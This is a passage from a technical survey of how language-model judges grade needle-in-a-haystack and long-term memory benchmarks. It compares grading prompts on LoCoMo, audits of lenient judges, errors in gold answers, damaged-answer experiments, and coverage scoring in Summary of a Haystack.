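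Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026), in *ListQA*, also scored the same answers with both word overlap and a language model judge, on questions whose answers are lists. They suggest word overlap as a cheap substitute for the judge in early testing, but consider it worse at telling strong answers from weak ones.

### Matching first and judging the rest

A tester can combine the two methods by accepting every exact match and sending only the remaining answers to a judge. This works because exact match rarely accepts a wrong answer, though it rejects many right ones. *CLEV* (2025) found that when exact match identified a match, people strongly agreed with it. Ho and colleagues used the two-stage method and got scores similar to those from having the judge grade every answer.

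How many answers exact matching can settle without the judge depends on how the tested model writes. On one of Ho and colleagues' datasets, 61% of Llama 3.1 70B's answers matched exactly, which left 39% for the judge. Only 1.2% of an early Mistral model's answers matched, so nearly all of them went to the judge. A substring check as the first stage would catch more correct answers, but it would also accept denials and outdated facts without sending them to the judge.

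Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran use ROUGE-1 to pair each item in the model's list with the most similar item in the reference, and the judge then decides whether each pair matches. For two lists of ten items, this takes ten verdicts instead of 100. However, a paraphrase that shares no words with its reference item could be paired with the wrong one, and the judge would then reject a correct answer.

### Choosing a method

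Substring matching is the better choice when the tester can plant a distinctive name, number or code and ask for that alone. The needle should be long enough not to appear by chance, and if the model reasons before answering, the program should search only the final answer. Matching also has an advantage in languages where nobody has tested the judge. *LoraxBench* (2025), which covers 20 Indonesian languages, uses a judge alongside substring matching because matching may be too strict, but questions whether the judge is reliable in languages with little training data.

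For long passages that the model must reproduce word for word, a sequence similarity score is more informative than a yes-or-no judgment. F1 and ROUGE are useful as quick checks during development, but they shouldn't be the only basis for deciding whether a sentence contains a fact.

A language model judge is worth paying for when the needle is an ordinary statement with several parts, like the advice about Dolores Park, or when the model might deny the fact or confuse it with an older version. If many answers are short and some are not, trying text matching first will save money without changing the score much. In all these cases, the tester should read a sample of both accepted and rejected answers alongside the text around the needle.

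## How much does the wording of the grading prompt change the verdict?

A grading prompt sets how close an answer must come to the reference, so two testers who give the same answers to the same judge can publish different recall scores if their prompts differ. This is easy to see on LoCoMo, because many research groups test their memory systems on it and they don't all use the same prompt. *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* explains that language models generated LoCoMo's conversations from invented personas and timelines of events, and that human annotators then checked and edited them. The conversations average 600 turns and 16,000 tokens, over up to 32 sessions. Testers usually report results on 1,540 questions about ten conversations, leaving out another 446 that the conversations don't answer.

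### The "generous" prompt

One widely copied LoCoMo prompt is associated with Mem0, a company that makes memory software for AI agents. *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the prompt and credits it to Mem0 and to EverMemOS, another memory system. The judge receives a question, a "gold" answer (LoCoMo's name for the reference) and the generated answer, which it labels CORRECT or WRONG. The prompt's sample question, about what the speaker got on a trip to Hawaii, has the gold answer "A shell necklace". The prompt then tells the judge to be "generous" and to accept a longer answer "as long as it touches on the same topic as the gold answer". For questions about time, the generated answer must refer to the same date or period as the gold answer but can use any format.

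The rule about longer answers is sensibly meant to keep a system from losing marks for writing a full sentence when the reference is three words long. But a judge that followed it literally would accept answers that touch on the same topic without containing the fact. If the fact is that the speaker brought home a shell necklace from Hawaii, an answer naming any other souvenir from there would pass.

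Several 2026 papers reuse this wording. *Latent Personal Memory* follows Mem0's protocol with GPT-5-mini as the judge, and *LycheeMemory V2* uses the same sentences with GPT-4o-mini. Both describe the prompt as stricter than it is. *Latent Personal Memory* calls it lenient about surface form, such as paraphrases and date formats, and *LycheeMemory V2* says the judge checks whether the answer is semantically consistent with the reference. Neither description mentions the topic rule, so readers would have to look at the prompts to learn about it.

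Other groups wrote their own prompts. In *CoMem* (2026), GPT-4o accepts any answer that matches in meaning but rejects contradictions, omissions and refusals. Gadzhiev and Kislov note that one memory system uses a five-point scale and that another's prompt is unpublished. These differences make LoCoMo scores hard to compare across papers. *CoMem* reports 48.6% on the 1,540 questions, while Bao and colleagues report 89.1% and 93.7% for their own system with two different answering models. The systems, models and prompts all differ, so these figures don't show how much of the gap comes from the grading. *ATANT v1.1* (2026), a critique of memory benchmarks, reports that several practitioners ran Mem0's open-source benchmark code and couldn't reproduce published LoCoMo scores.

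### A strict prompt and a middle course

The judge in *InfoMem* accepts an answer only if it contains the reference with exactly the same meaning and nothing meaningful is missing or added. It may ignore trivial differences such as articles, punctuation and capital letters, and must return 0 if unsure. *InfoMem* uses this prompt on LongMemEval and on CorpusQA, a test of questions about document collections, so it has no LoCoMo score to compare with those from the generous prompt.

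*Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026), a paper on what a memory system should keep when space is limited, uses a moderately strict grading prompt on LoCoMo. Its judges accept paraphrases and "harmless omissions" if the essential information is present. They reject answers that give the wrong entity, event, time or relation, or that are too vague to be equivalent to the reference. Two judges grade each answer separately, and the paper averages their scores.

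These judges see only the reference and the response, without the question, which makes it harder to decide which details are essential. If the reference is "a shell necklace", the question might have been what the speaker bought or what the necklace was made of. Omitting "shell" from the response is arguably harmless in the first case, but in the second it omits the whole answer.

### Four answers under three prompts

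Suppose the conversation mentions that the speaker got a shell necklace in Hawaii but gives no other details about it. The table shows the verdicts that the three prompts seem to require for four possible answers. These verdicts come from reading the instructions, not from an experiment, so a real judge might decide differently.

| Answer | Generous | Middle | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shell necklace. | Accept | Accept | Accept |
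| A necklace made of seashells. | Accept | Accept | Probably accept |
| You got a surfboard in Hawaii. | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| A shell necklace, which your sister chose for you. | Accept | Probably accept | Reject |

The verdict on the seashells paraphrase under the strict prompt is uncertain, because the prompt allows different wording with the same meaning but lists only trivial differences as ones to ignore. *InfoMem* describes its rule as accepting paraphrases that preserve the complete meaning, but a judge that reads the prompt literally could still reject this one.

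The sister in the last answer is made up. This detail doesn't contradict the reference, so it breaks no rule in the middle prompt, which prohibits contradictions but not additions. The strict prompt prohibits additions, so the answer fails, and it would fail even if the added detail were true.

If the judge's only task is to decide whether the planted fact is present, it should accept every answer except the surfboard. The middle prompt comes closest to this result. Under the generous prompt, the judge accepts an answer that lacks the fact, and under the strict one it rejects an answer that.contains it. A tester can remove the remaining doubt about the sister by adding a sentence to the prompt that allows extra details if they don't conflict with the reference. *HippoCamp* (2026), a test of AI agents on personal computers, and *Beyond Memory Construction* both use this rule.

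"A necklace" would be harder to grade than any of these four. The judge would accept it under the generous prompt and reject it under the strict one. Under the middle prompt, the verdict would depend on whether the judge considers it harmless to leave out the shell. *OmniMemBench* (2026) would probably give it 0.5, the score for answers that identify the main entity but are vague or incomplete. *Beyond Memory Construction* would probably label it partially correct, which adds nothing to the final score.

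### Giving the judge deliberately wrong answers

*We audited LoCoMo* (penfieldlabs, 2026) suggests that judges don't apply the topic rule quite so literally. penfieldlabs generated deliberately wrong answers on the right topic for all 1,540 questions. GPT-4o-mini, graded them using the configuration and prompts from published evaluations, and accepted 62.81%, or about 967 answers. It accepted nearly two-thirds of the vague answers that identified the topic but missed every specific detail, but caught about 89% of specific errors, such as a wrong name or date.

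The judge would probably reject the surfboard, even though the wording allows it. The topic rule seems to matter most when an answer, such as "You brought back a souvenir," names nothing that conflicts with the reference. Memory systems tend to give this kind of answer when they find the right conversation but extract nothing from it.

How much a lenient prompt raises a system's score depends on how the system fails. Suppose two systems each return 60% of the facts. If the first gives a specific wrong answer to every other question, the judge accepts about 11% of those answers, and the system scores about 64%. If the second gives vague answers instead, the judge accepts about 63% of them, and the system scores about 85%. A lenient prompt can therefore change rankings as well as scores. But the 63% rate comes from answers written to be wrong, and a real system may give few answers like them,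 so penfieldlabs goes too far in arguing that score differences smaller than that rate can't be interpreted.

The audit also can't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the judge, because it didn't grade the same answers with a stricter prompt. GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model, and a stronger one might have rejected more of the vague answers. In *User as Code* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 regraded answers that a Gemini model had graded with the same generous prompt. Claude's LoCoMo scores were 2 to 6 percentage points lower for every system, but the ranking didn't change. On LongMemEval the scores fell by less than 2 points, which the paper links to answers there more often repeating the source word for word, leaving less room for generous grading.

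### Regrading the same answers with a different prompt

To isolate the effect of wording, a tester has to keep the answers and the judge fixed. Chanhnourack (2026), in *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation*, did this with 72 LongMemEval questions about facts that had changed during the conversations. A memory system had answered each question twice, and GPT-4o graded the 144 saved answers three times with LongMemEval's official prompt and three times with a modified version. The modified version added two sentences, saying that an equivalent answer counts as correct and that an answer with only some of the required information does not.

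In all six comparisons, the official prompt accepted 70 of the 72 answers and the modified one accepted 69, with the same question causing the difference each time. On the full benchmark of 500 questions, switching to the official prompt would have raised the first set of answers from 479 correct to 480 and left the second at 475. An earlier regrading of the first set with the prompt unchanged had altered three verdicts, so the two extra sentences had less effect than running the judge again.

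This is reassuring only for small changes to a prompt. The two versions were close in meaning, whereas the generous and strict LoCoMo rules define a correct answer differently. The system had also answered about 97% of the questions correctly, so there were few borderline answers for the wording to affect.

Chanhnourack also found that the ranking of two answering models depended on the judge. One model led by 479 to 474 with GPT-4o as the judge, and the other led by 471 to 469 with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the same prompts. Both gaps are small enough to be chance. The same model scored higher with both judges on 470 of the questions, so the reversal came entirely from the other 30, where the right response is that the conversations contain no answer.

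Wording has a larger effect when the judge has to choose a number on an unfamiliar scale. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) had judges grade answers on unusual ranges, such as 6.2 to 7.2. Telling the judge to give the maximum to a fully correct answer cut the rate of disagreements larger than 10 points from 64.8% to 3.2% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and from 93.7% to 28.6% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. Needle tests would probably gain less, because they don't use such scales and Kamradt's rubric already defines its top grade. RAND, a research organisation, compared five ways to improve automated graders on essays, biology questions and safety tests. Using a single rubric gave the largest improvement over the baseline, ahead of more elaborate methods such as splitting up the criteria or optimising the prompt automatically.

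### Examples and explanations

The Hawaii example in the generous prompt gives the judge a question and a gold answer, but no generated answer with a verdict. It shows how short the references are but doesn't help the judge decide borderline cases. A tester could add the surfboard, marked WRONG, and the seashells, marked CORRECT. These would show the intended rule more clearly than the word "generous" does.

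Prompts also differ in whether the judge explains its verdict before giving it, afterward, or not at all. A language model writes its reply from beginning to end, so a written explanation can influence the verdict only if it comes first. *InfoMem* and the generous prompt both ask for the reason first. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* asks for the score first and uses the explanations only as a sanity check. *CoMem* allows only the label. Each of these papers used only one format, so their scores can't show whether explaining first makes a judge more accurate. The order probably matters less for models that reason internally before they reply.

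### Verdicts that the program can't read

The generous prompt ends with two conflicting instructions, as Machlab and Battle's did. The judge should write a one-sentence explanation and finish with CORRECT or WRONG, but it should also return only the label in JSON, a structured data format. Bao and colleagues' program reads the JSON label even if explanatory text surrounds it. If the judge follows the first instruction and ends with the bare word CORRECT, the program scores the answer 0. Empty replies, malformed JSON and failed requests also score 0, and the program doesn't retry them.

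Bao and colleagues saved only the final ones and zeros, so a zero can mean a wrong answer, a badly formatted reply or a failed request. They acknowledge that nobody can now work out how many zeros came from failures. The judge graded each of the 1,540 answers three times, giving 4,620 verdicts per run. In the two runs behind their main comparison, zeros made up 10.9% and 6.3% of the verdicts, while their system led its closest competitor by only 0.95 and 0.65 points. Failures could only have lowered their system's score, but they may have lowered the competitors' scores too, so the true lead is uncertain.

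Few of the judge's replies are likely to be unreadable by the program that extracts the verdict. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) checked the raw replies from 486,620 grading calls on cybersecurity questions and found that fewer than 0.01% needed a more tolerant program to read them. That judge had to fill in a fixed JSON format, though, and a prompt with conflicting instructions could produce more unreadable replies.

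Interruptions to the judge's service can cause far more missing verdicts than bad formatting. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), one of GPT-5 mini's 8,750 replies on a software test was unreadable, but Claude Opus 5.5 stopped returning verdicts with 1,097 of its 8,750 answers left to grade. Counting those as zeros would have marked an eighth of the answers wrong for reasons unrelated to their content, so the study analysed Claude separately, on the answers it had graded. When a reply is unreadable, the study asks the judge once more, counts any remaining failure as a negative verdict, and repeats the analysis without the failures to see whether the result changes. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) also counts failures as errors, but separately reports how many came from the model provider, the connection and the format of the reply. A needle tester who saved the raw replies could easily do both.

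### When the gold answer is wrong

Leniency is defensible on LoCoMo because a judge that follows the gold answers exactly will also reproduce their errors. penfieldlabs found errors in 99 of the 1,540 gold answers, or 6.4%. One gold answer is "Ferrari 488 GTB", but the conversation mentions only "this beauty", with a picture captioned "a red sports car". The car's model appears only in a search term that an annotator used to find the picture. A system that answered "a red sports car" would have read the conversation correctly. A judge given the generous prompt would accept this answer, but one given the strict prompt would reject it.

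Leniency doesn't help with every kind of error. In another case, a speaker refers on a Thursday to "last Saturday", and the gold answer gives the date of the Sunday. The generous prompt requires the same date, so it would still penalise a system that gave the right one. *Cognis* (2026) tolerates off-by-one errors on questions about time, so it might accept the right date. Another 24 gold answers attribute a statement to the wrong speaker.

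penfieldlabs calculates that a perfect system could score only about 93.6%, assuming that the judge always sides with the gold answer. Bao and colleagues' best run scored 94.5%, with 4,368 of its 4,620 verdicts positive. The 1,441 questions without errors account for at most 4,323 of these, so if the audit is right, the judge accepted answers to faulty questions at least 45 times. In some of these cases the system may have been right and the judge generous. In others the system may have made the same mistake as the gold answer, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

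Strict judges also reject answers that do match the reference. *Route to Remember* (2026) examined 97 memory questions that all five of its methods had failed. The methods had made real mistakes in 53% of them, but nearly half of the failures came from faulty references or grading rules. In 11% of the cases, the judge rejected a response that contained the reference answer word for word. Questions that every method fails are likely to include unusually many faulty ones, so these grading errors would be much less common across a whole benchmark. The judge in *Beyond Case Law* was similarly strict.

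Correcting the 99 faulty gold answers would be better than compensating for them with a generous prompt, which also gives credit to vague answers on all the other questions. A generous prompt is even harder to justify in a planted-fact test, because the tester writes the fact and can make sure that the reference answer matches it. The judge still needs to accept paraphrases and extra details, but there is no reason for it to accept an answer that is merely on the right topic.

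## Does a judge notice when the fact has been altered, shortened or padded?

Judges usually notice when an answer omits or replaces part of the planted material, but they more often miss items that the tested model has added. The clearest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately introduce errors into correct answers, so they know the right verdict without asking human raters. The LoCoMo audit by penfieldlabs did this, but it used only wrong answers and so couldn't measure how often the judge rejects correct ones. Two larger experiments vary the errors more systematically. One tests yes-or-no verdicts on lists of needles, and the other tests how far a judge lowers a similarity score when a single sentence changes.

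### Lists with items removed, added or replaced

In *Sequential-NIAH*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues at Tencent (2025) built a needle test in which each question has several needles that belong in a particular order. In one example, the needles are diary entries by an invented person, Donald Anderson, who took a photo walk on 11 August 2000 and a guided tour on 15 August. The researchers shuffle the entries, scatter them through a text of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, and ask the tested model what the diary contains. Other questions are about dealings between two countries over a period, or the steps of a procedure, such as rescuing burnt rice.

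To find out how well judges grade such lists, Yu and colleagues edited the reference answers. They left all the items in some answers, removed items from others, and added random items to others. In a fourth group they did both, so that wrong items took the place of right ones. They also shuffled the order of about half the answers in each group. The judge then saw the question, the reference and the edited answer, and had to label the answer correct or incorrect. The table shows how often each judge gave the right label:

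| Edit to the answer | Answers | Claude 3.5 | GPT-4o | Trained judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chronological questions** | | | | |
| No items changed | 241 | 85.1% | 90.9% | 95.9% |
| Items removed | 235 | 93.6% | 97.4% | 100% |
| Items added | 265 | 77.7% | 85.3% | 100% |
| Items replaced | 229 | 95.2% | 97.4% | 100% |
| **Questions about procedures** | | | | |
| No items changed | 229 | 86.0% | 99.1% | 100% |
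| Items removed | 249 | 93.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Items added | 266 | 85.3% | 99.2% | 100% |
| Items replaced | 246 | 82.1% | 100% | 100% |
| **All answers** | 1,960 | 87.1% | 96.1% | 99.5% |

Yu and colleagues made the trained judge by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, for this task. Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o are both from 2024, so current models would probably make fewer mistakes.

### Why added items are easy to miss

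Both general models did worst on chronological questions when the answer contained extra items. GPT-4o wrongly accepted 39 of these 265 answers, compared with six of the 235 with items removed. Claude 3.5 wrongly accepted 59 of the padded answers. It made this mistake most often when the list was otherwise in the right order, accepting about a third of those answers.

A likely reason judges miss padding is that a padded answer can still contain every item in the reference. To notice the addition, the judge must also check that each item in the answer appears in the reference. The grading prompts may also have contributed. Under the prompt for procedures, the judge should accept only a complete match in order, and an extra step visibly breaks the sequence. Under the prompt for chronological questions, the judge should accept an answer if its "conclusion" matches that of the reference and it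 meets the requirements of the question. Neither prompt mentions additions, and a list of diary entries has no clear conclusion.

Yu and colleagues count a padded answer as incorrect because they want a complete list with nothing invented. A judge that only checks whether the planted entries are present should accept a padded answer, since it contains all of them. By that standard, these judges were far too strict. GPT-4o accepted only 41 of the 531 padded answers, and Claude 3.5 accepted only 98.

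Extra details in real answers can be true, but the judge in *Beyond Case Law* tended to mark answers down when the official reference was short and the tested model gave more specific details. It also accepted some generic answers that left out an essential name, such as the Ministry of National Defense.

Judges can also confuse different kinds of error. *RUMBA* (2026), a Russian-language benchmark of how well AI systems remember their users, includes a manual classification of two judges' mistakes. The most common mistake by one judge, DeepSeek-R1, was labelling a wrong answer "incomplete" (30 cases). This doesn't affect a yes-or-no score if wrong and incomplete answers both count as failures. But DeepSeek-R1 also labelled 21 wrong answers correct and 11 "overinformative", a label for right answers with unnecessary detail. The other judge, POLLUX, tended to be stricter, penalising missing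 information and unsupported extras. Of its mistakes that affected the yes-or-no result, 37 were too harsh and 21 too lenient.

### What the overall accuracy hides

Most of the 1,960 answers in the Tencent experiment were wrong by design. The group with no items changed includes shuffled lists, which are wrong if the question asks for a particular order. Only 294 answers deserved to be accepted, so a judge that labelled everything incorrect would have scored 85%, barely less than Claude 3.5. Separating the two kinds of answer gives a better picture:

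| Judge | Good answers accepted (of 294) | Bad answers rejected (of 1,666) | All verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 254 (86.4%) | 1,453 (87.2%) | 87.1% |
| GPT-4o | 279 (94.9%) | 1,604 (96.3%) | 96.1% |
| Trained judge | 286 (97.3%) | 1,664 (99.9%) | 99.5% |
| Always "incorrect" | 0 (0%) | 1,666 (100%) | 85.0% |

The middle columns are the judges' sensitivity and specificity. Claude 3.5 clearly did much more than reject everything, even though its overall accuracy was only two points higher.

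Most of the answers the judges wrongly rejected were lists in a different order from the reference, on questions that didn't specify an order. Of 52 such answers, Claude 3.5 rejected 27, GPT-4o 15 and the trained judge eight. The references are always in chronological order, so the judges apparently treated that order as a requirement. Some of the questions are also ambiguous. One template asks what events a diary records, and a reader could reasonably expect the answer to be in chronological order.

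GPT-4o accepted all 242 answers that had the same items as the reference in the same order. Claude 3.5 wrongly rejected 13 of them, 12 on procedures. Testing the judge only on damaged answers would not have revealed these false negatives.

### Training a judge on damaged answers

Yu and colleagues trained their judge, a Qwen model, on 6,000 edited answers, half in English and half in Chinese. They knew the right label for each because they had made the edits. They gave GPT-4o the question, both answers and the right label, and asked it to explain the label. The judge then learned to produce the label and the explanation from the question and the two answers alone. The labels came from the edits rather than from GPT-4o, which is how the trained judge could end up more accurate than GPT-4o.

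On a server with eight GPUs, the trained judge takes about half a second per answer and about 16 minutes for the 2,000 questions in the full test. It made ten mistakes on the 1,960 edited answers, all on shuffled lists where it had to decide whether the question required a particular order.

However, Yu and colleagues generated the test answers the same way as the training answers, from the same pool of questions and with the same kinds of damage. The edits started from the reference, so the remaining items presumably kept most of its wording. A tested model writes its own answer and may merge two diary entries, paraphrase them, or comment on the text. The 99.5% figure shows that the judge learned to recognise these edits, but its accuracy on real answers could be lower.

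The results for real answers give some reason for concern. Yu and colleagues used the trained judge's explanations to sort each tested model's failures. GPT-4o, here as a tested model, failed 1,433 of the 2,000 questions, and 936 of those failures had a fault classified as "others", which mostly means that the answer was irrelevant or contained additional content. The training edits included extra list items, but not everything a model might add. Some of GPT-4o's answers may therefore have failed because the judge was unfamiliar with their style. Many had other faults as well, so it isn't clear how much this lowered GPT-4o's score.

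Other research on trained judges is mixed. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) found that they struggle with questions they did not see in training and with answers from newer, stronger models. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared six trained judges with the models they were built from and found that most were more robust. Training can improve a judge, but a tester who changes the needles or adds a new model should check the judge again.

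### Comparing a document with an altered copy

Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026), at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, made much smaller changes in *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*. The judge reads a document and a copy that differs in one sentence, the "needle", and isn't told whether or where to look for it. It then scores how similar the two documents are in meaning from 0 to 100, rather than giving a yes-or-no verdict on the needle.

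The researchers took passages from Wikipedia and automatically altered one sentence in each. Some alterations negated the sentence, so that "Caesar was a Roman general" became "Caesar was not a Roman general". Others replaced a name, place, language or date with another of the same type from the same article. In an article on Cleopatra, this changed the name of the dynasty's founder from Ptolemy I Soter to Cleopatra. The rest replaced "and" with "or", or the reverse.

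They then put zero to nine sentences before the altered sentence and zero to nine after it, which gives 100 arrangements and documents of one to 19 sentences. The surrounding sentences came either from the same article or from an unrelated one. Each arrangement used at least 100 documents for each of the three alterations and two kinds of surroundings, so each judge scored at least 60,000 pairs. The seven judges were GPT-4o, three versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and the open model Gemma 4. They used only articles that allowed all three alterations, so that the alterations could be compared.

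All seven judges ranked the three alterations in the same order of severity and penalized negation most, but their average scores for a single sentence compared with its negation ranged from 18 to 52. The prompt defines a score of 0 to 25 as meaning that the documents have significantly different meanings, and a score of 51 to 75 as meaning that their similarities outweigh their differences, so the most severe and most lenient judges placed the same kind of change two categories apart.

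Neither judge was necessarily wrong, because the prompt asks for an overall impression of similarity, and a sentence and its negation have the same subject and nearly the same words but make opposite claims. The study can show that judges differ and that a judge's score depends on things other than the size of the change, but it has no correct score to compare them with.

### Position, surroundings and repeated scoring

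Some judges penalised the same change more heavily when it came earlier in the document. In a previous version of the study, most of the five judges did this, even in documents of four to eight sentences. GPT-5 did the opposite when the surrounding text came from the same article. A tested model could therefore lose more marks for getting the planted fact wrong in its first sentence than for making the same mistake at the end.

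In almost all settings, judges gave higher similarity scores when the altered sentence was among unrelated sentences than among related ones. Aksoy and colleagues suggest that related sentences can contradict the alteration and make it more noticeable. For example, an article contradicts itself if it says that Cleopatra was not queen of Egypt and then describes her reign.

This finding needs some caution because the earlier version reported the reverse: all five judges gave lower scores when the surroundings were unrelated. It also found that judges penalized negation the least of the three alterations, rather than the most. GPT-4o was a judge in both versions, so the change of judges can't fully explain the reversal. The method also changed. The first version inserted "not" after the main verb, which could produce unnatural phrases such as "published not", while the revised one uses "did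 not publish". The researchers also debugged their code and began using the same articles for all three alterations. The revised results are more trustworthy, but the reversal shows how much such findings can depend on how researchers construct the errors.

The same judge can also give the same pair different scores. When there were no surrounding sentences, the runs with related and unrelated surroundings contained identical pairs, so each judge scored each pair twice. Depending on the judge, the two scores matched exactly for 19% to 70% of pairs and differed by 2.5 to 10.8 points on average. Averaging over 100 documents removes most of this variation, but a needle test that runs each combination of length and depth only once has no repeated scores to average for that combination.

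### Four prompts and a check with identical documents

To see whether the results came from the wording of the prompt, Aksoy and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gemma 4 and three other prompts:

| Prompt | What the judge does |
|---|---|
| Main | Scores similarity from 0 to 100, with four described ranges |
| No ranges | Scores similarity from 0 to 100 without descriptions of the ranges |
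| Six levels | Chooses among six levels, from "completely dissimilar" to "completely equivalent" |
| Triples | Lists the facts in each document separately, and a program compares the lists |

In the six-level prompt, the levels distinguish between important and unimportant differences. In the last prompt, each fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Caesar; was; a Roman general). The score is

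score = 100 × (triples in both documents) / (different triples in either document)

The prompts changed the size of the effects but not their direction. This makes it less likely that the effects come from the wording of one prompt, at least for Gemma 4. The other six judges used only the main prompt.

Each prompt was also tested on 2,000 pairs of identical documents, ten for each combination of arrangement and kind of surroundings. These pairs show what score a prompt gives when nothing has changed. Without them, a tester who saw a score of 90 couldn't tell whether the judge had noticed the altered sentence or usually gave 90 to a perfect match. The check is especially important for the triples prompt, because Gemma 4 reads the two documents separately. It may word or divide the same facts differently each time, and the program would count this as a difference in meaning.

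### Cutoffs and long answers

A tester needs a cutoff to turn similarity scores into verdicts, and the same cutoff can be strict with one judge and lenient with another. At a cutoff of 50, the judge that averaged 52 for negated sentences would accept many of them, while the judge that averaged 18 would accept far fewer. A tester who replaces the judge therefore needs to choose the cutoff again, using answers whose correct verdicts are known. Even with the same judge, verdicts on scores close to the cutoff could change from one run to the next.

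The same caution applies to Kamradt's rubric and to Machlab and Battle's version of it, because both grade how well an answer aligns with the reference, which is partly a measure of similarity.

Long answers create a further problem, because one changed fact is a smaller part of the whole. The triples formula shows this exactly. If a document has n triples and one of them changes, the two versions share n − 1 triples and have n + 1 different triples between them:

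| Triples in each document | Score after changing one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 50 |
| 10 | 82 |
| 19 | 90 |
| 39 | 95 |

If the changed triple is the planted fact, the right verdict is the same in every row, but the score rises from 0 to 95 as the rest of the document grows. A judge that scores by overall impression doesn't use this formula, but it has the same problem. The main prompt reserves 76 to 100 for documents with identical or nearly identical meaning, and a 19-sentence document with one wrong date could reasonably qualify. The tester can avoid this by asking the judge whether the answer states the planted fact, rather than how similar it is to the reference. Asking the tested model for a short answer also helps.

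### Testing a judge before using it

A tester can run a small experiment of this kind with their own needle, and should include undamaged answers as well as damaged ones, because a judge that wrongly flags most correct answers might look excellent in a test made up entirely of faulty ones. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether seven judges noticed that an answer relied on a clause that had since been replaced, and paired the faulty answers with matched correct ones. Even when the judges saw both versions of the clause and a note of its current status, they flagged between 2 and 37 of the 42 correct answers, depending on the model. About three-quarters of their complaints about correct answers had nothing to do with whether the clause was still valid.

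For the Dolores Park needle, the damaged answers could name Golden Gate Park, leave out the sandwich, or say that visitors should not go to the park. The undamaged ones should include an exact copy, several paraphrases, and a correct answer with an extra detail, such as the mayor's recommendation. The paraphrases matter because an edited copy of the needle is easier to compare with the reference than an answer in the tested model's own words. The tester should also put the right and the wrong park in longer answers, sometimes in the first sentence and sometimes in the last, and run the judge several times on each. Counting the mistakes separately for each type of answer shows which rule to add to the grading prompt, and the overall error rates can later help correct the recall score.

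## How are answers judged when many facts were planted?

When a haystack contains many planted facts, the judge decides for each one whether the tested model's answer contains it. The answer is usually a long summary, and the recall score is the share of planted facts the judge finds in it. In Sequential-NIAH, the judge instead gave a single verdict on the whole list, so an answer with nine of ten facts scored the same as an answer with none. Separate verdicts would give credit for the nine facts present and show which one is missing.

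A long answer often contains part of a fact, so many of these judges have a third label between present and absent. In *Efficient Context Selection for Long-Context QA* (Taguchi, Maekawa and Bhutani, 2025), GPT-4o-mini gave 1 for a correct mention of the expected answer, 0.5 for a partly correct one and 0 for none.

### Summary of a Haystack

*Summary of a Haystack*, by Laban, Fabbri and colleagues at Salesforce (2024), is the early template for this kind of test. It uses ten haystacks, five of conversations and five of news articles. Each haystack has about 100 documents and 93,000 tokens, with about 62 planted facts, and each fact appears in at least five documents. The tested model gets a question about one subtopic, such as how a group of students deals with exam stress. It has to write one bullet point per planted fact and cite the documents that contain it.

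Kamradt's program pasted the needle into the haystack word for word. Here, a language model wrote the documents around the facts, and further model calls checked that each fact was there. This makes the reference slightly less certain than in Kamradt's test. In the news haystacks, the discrepancies that remained after the checks were mostly paraphrases and missing details.

The judge sees one planted fact and all the bullet points, but not the haystack. It labels the fact as fully covered, partly covered or not covered, which earns 100, 50 or 0, and names the bullet point that covers it. One of the paper's examples has three facts:

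| Planted fact | Closest bullet point | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A student suggests a 5-minute break after every 25 minutes of study, and finds the Pomodoro technique helpful | Describes the "25-5 minute Pomodoro Technique" | 100 |
| A student uses the meditation app Calm for 15 minutes each morning | Mentions Calm, but not the 15 minutes or the morning | 50 |
| A student does 10 minutes of deep breathing each night | None | 0 |

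The coverage score is (100 + 50 + 0) / 3 = 50. It would be 33 if only full coverage counted, and 67 if partial coverage counted as full. The summary's third bullet point, about structured schedules, matches none of the three facts, but it does not lower the score because coverage measures only how well the summary covers the listed facts.

A separate citation score compares the documents cited in the matching bullet point with those that contain the fact. The Pomodoro bullet point cites two documents, one of which is among the five that contain the fact, so precision is 50%, recall is 20% and F1 is 29. The Calm bullet point gets 73, so the average is 51. If the judge picks the wrong bullet point, the program checks the wrong citations.

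### How the judge compared with people

To see how far people agree on such labels, Laban and colleagues had four people label 240 facts in 35 summaries. Their coverage scores correlated at 0.77 on average. Two professional annotators then labelled 200 summaries, which took 13 hours and cost $325, and five language models labelled the same summaries:

| Judge | Correlation with people | Right bullet point | Cost |
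|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.751 | 89.3% | $15.10 |
| GPT-4o with nine examples | 0.719 | 89.2% | $26.10 |
| GPT-4o | 0.716 | 88.9% | $6.90 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.677 | 87.9% | $23.80 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.498 | 87.7% | $0.40 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.495 | 86.7% | $1.30 |

Including the nine worked examples, three for each label, almost quadrupled GPT-4o's cost and barely changed its correlation, so Laban and colleagues chose GPT-4o without them. It judged about seven facts per summary, giving about 1,350 verdicts in total at half a cent per verdict.

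GPT-4o's correlation of 0.716 looks close to the 0.77 between people, although the two figures come from different sets of summaries. Correlation also doesn't measure whether a judge is too generous, because adding ten points to every score would leave it unchanged.

### Tests for favouritism and length

The appendix to *Summary of a Haystack* checks for this by subtracting the human coverage score from the judge's. The differences below are in percentage points, for six of the nine models that wrote summaries:

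| Model that wrote the summary | GPT-4o as judge | Claude 3 Opus as judge | Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +0.9 | +5.0 | +4.8 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | +2.7 | −0.1 | −1.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | +5.9 | +3.4 | +4.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | +8.8 | +6.5 | +6.5 |
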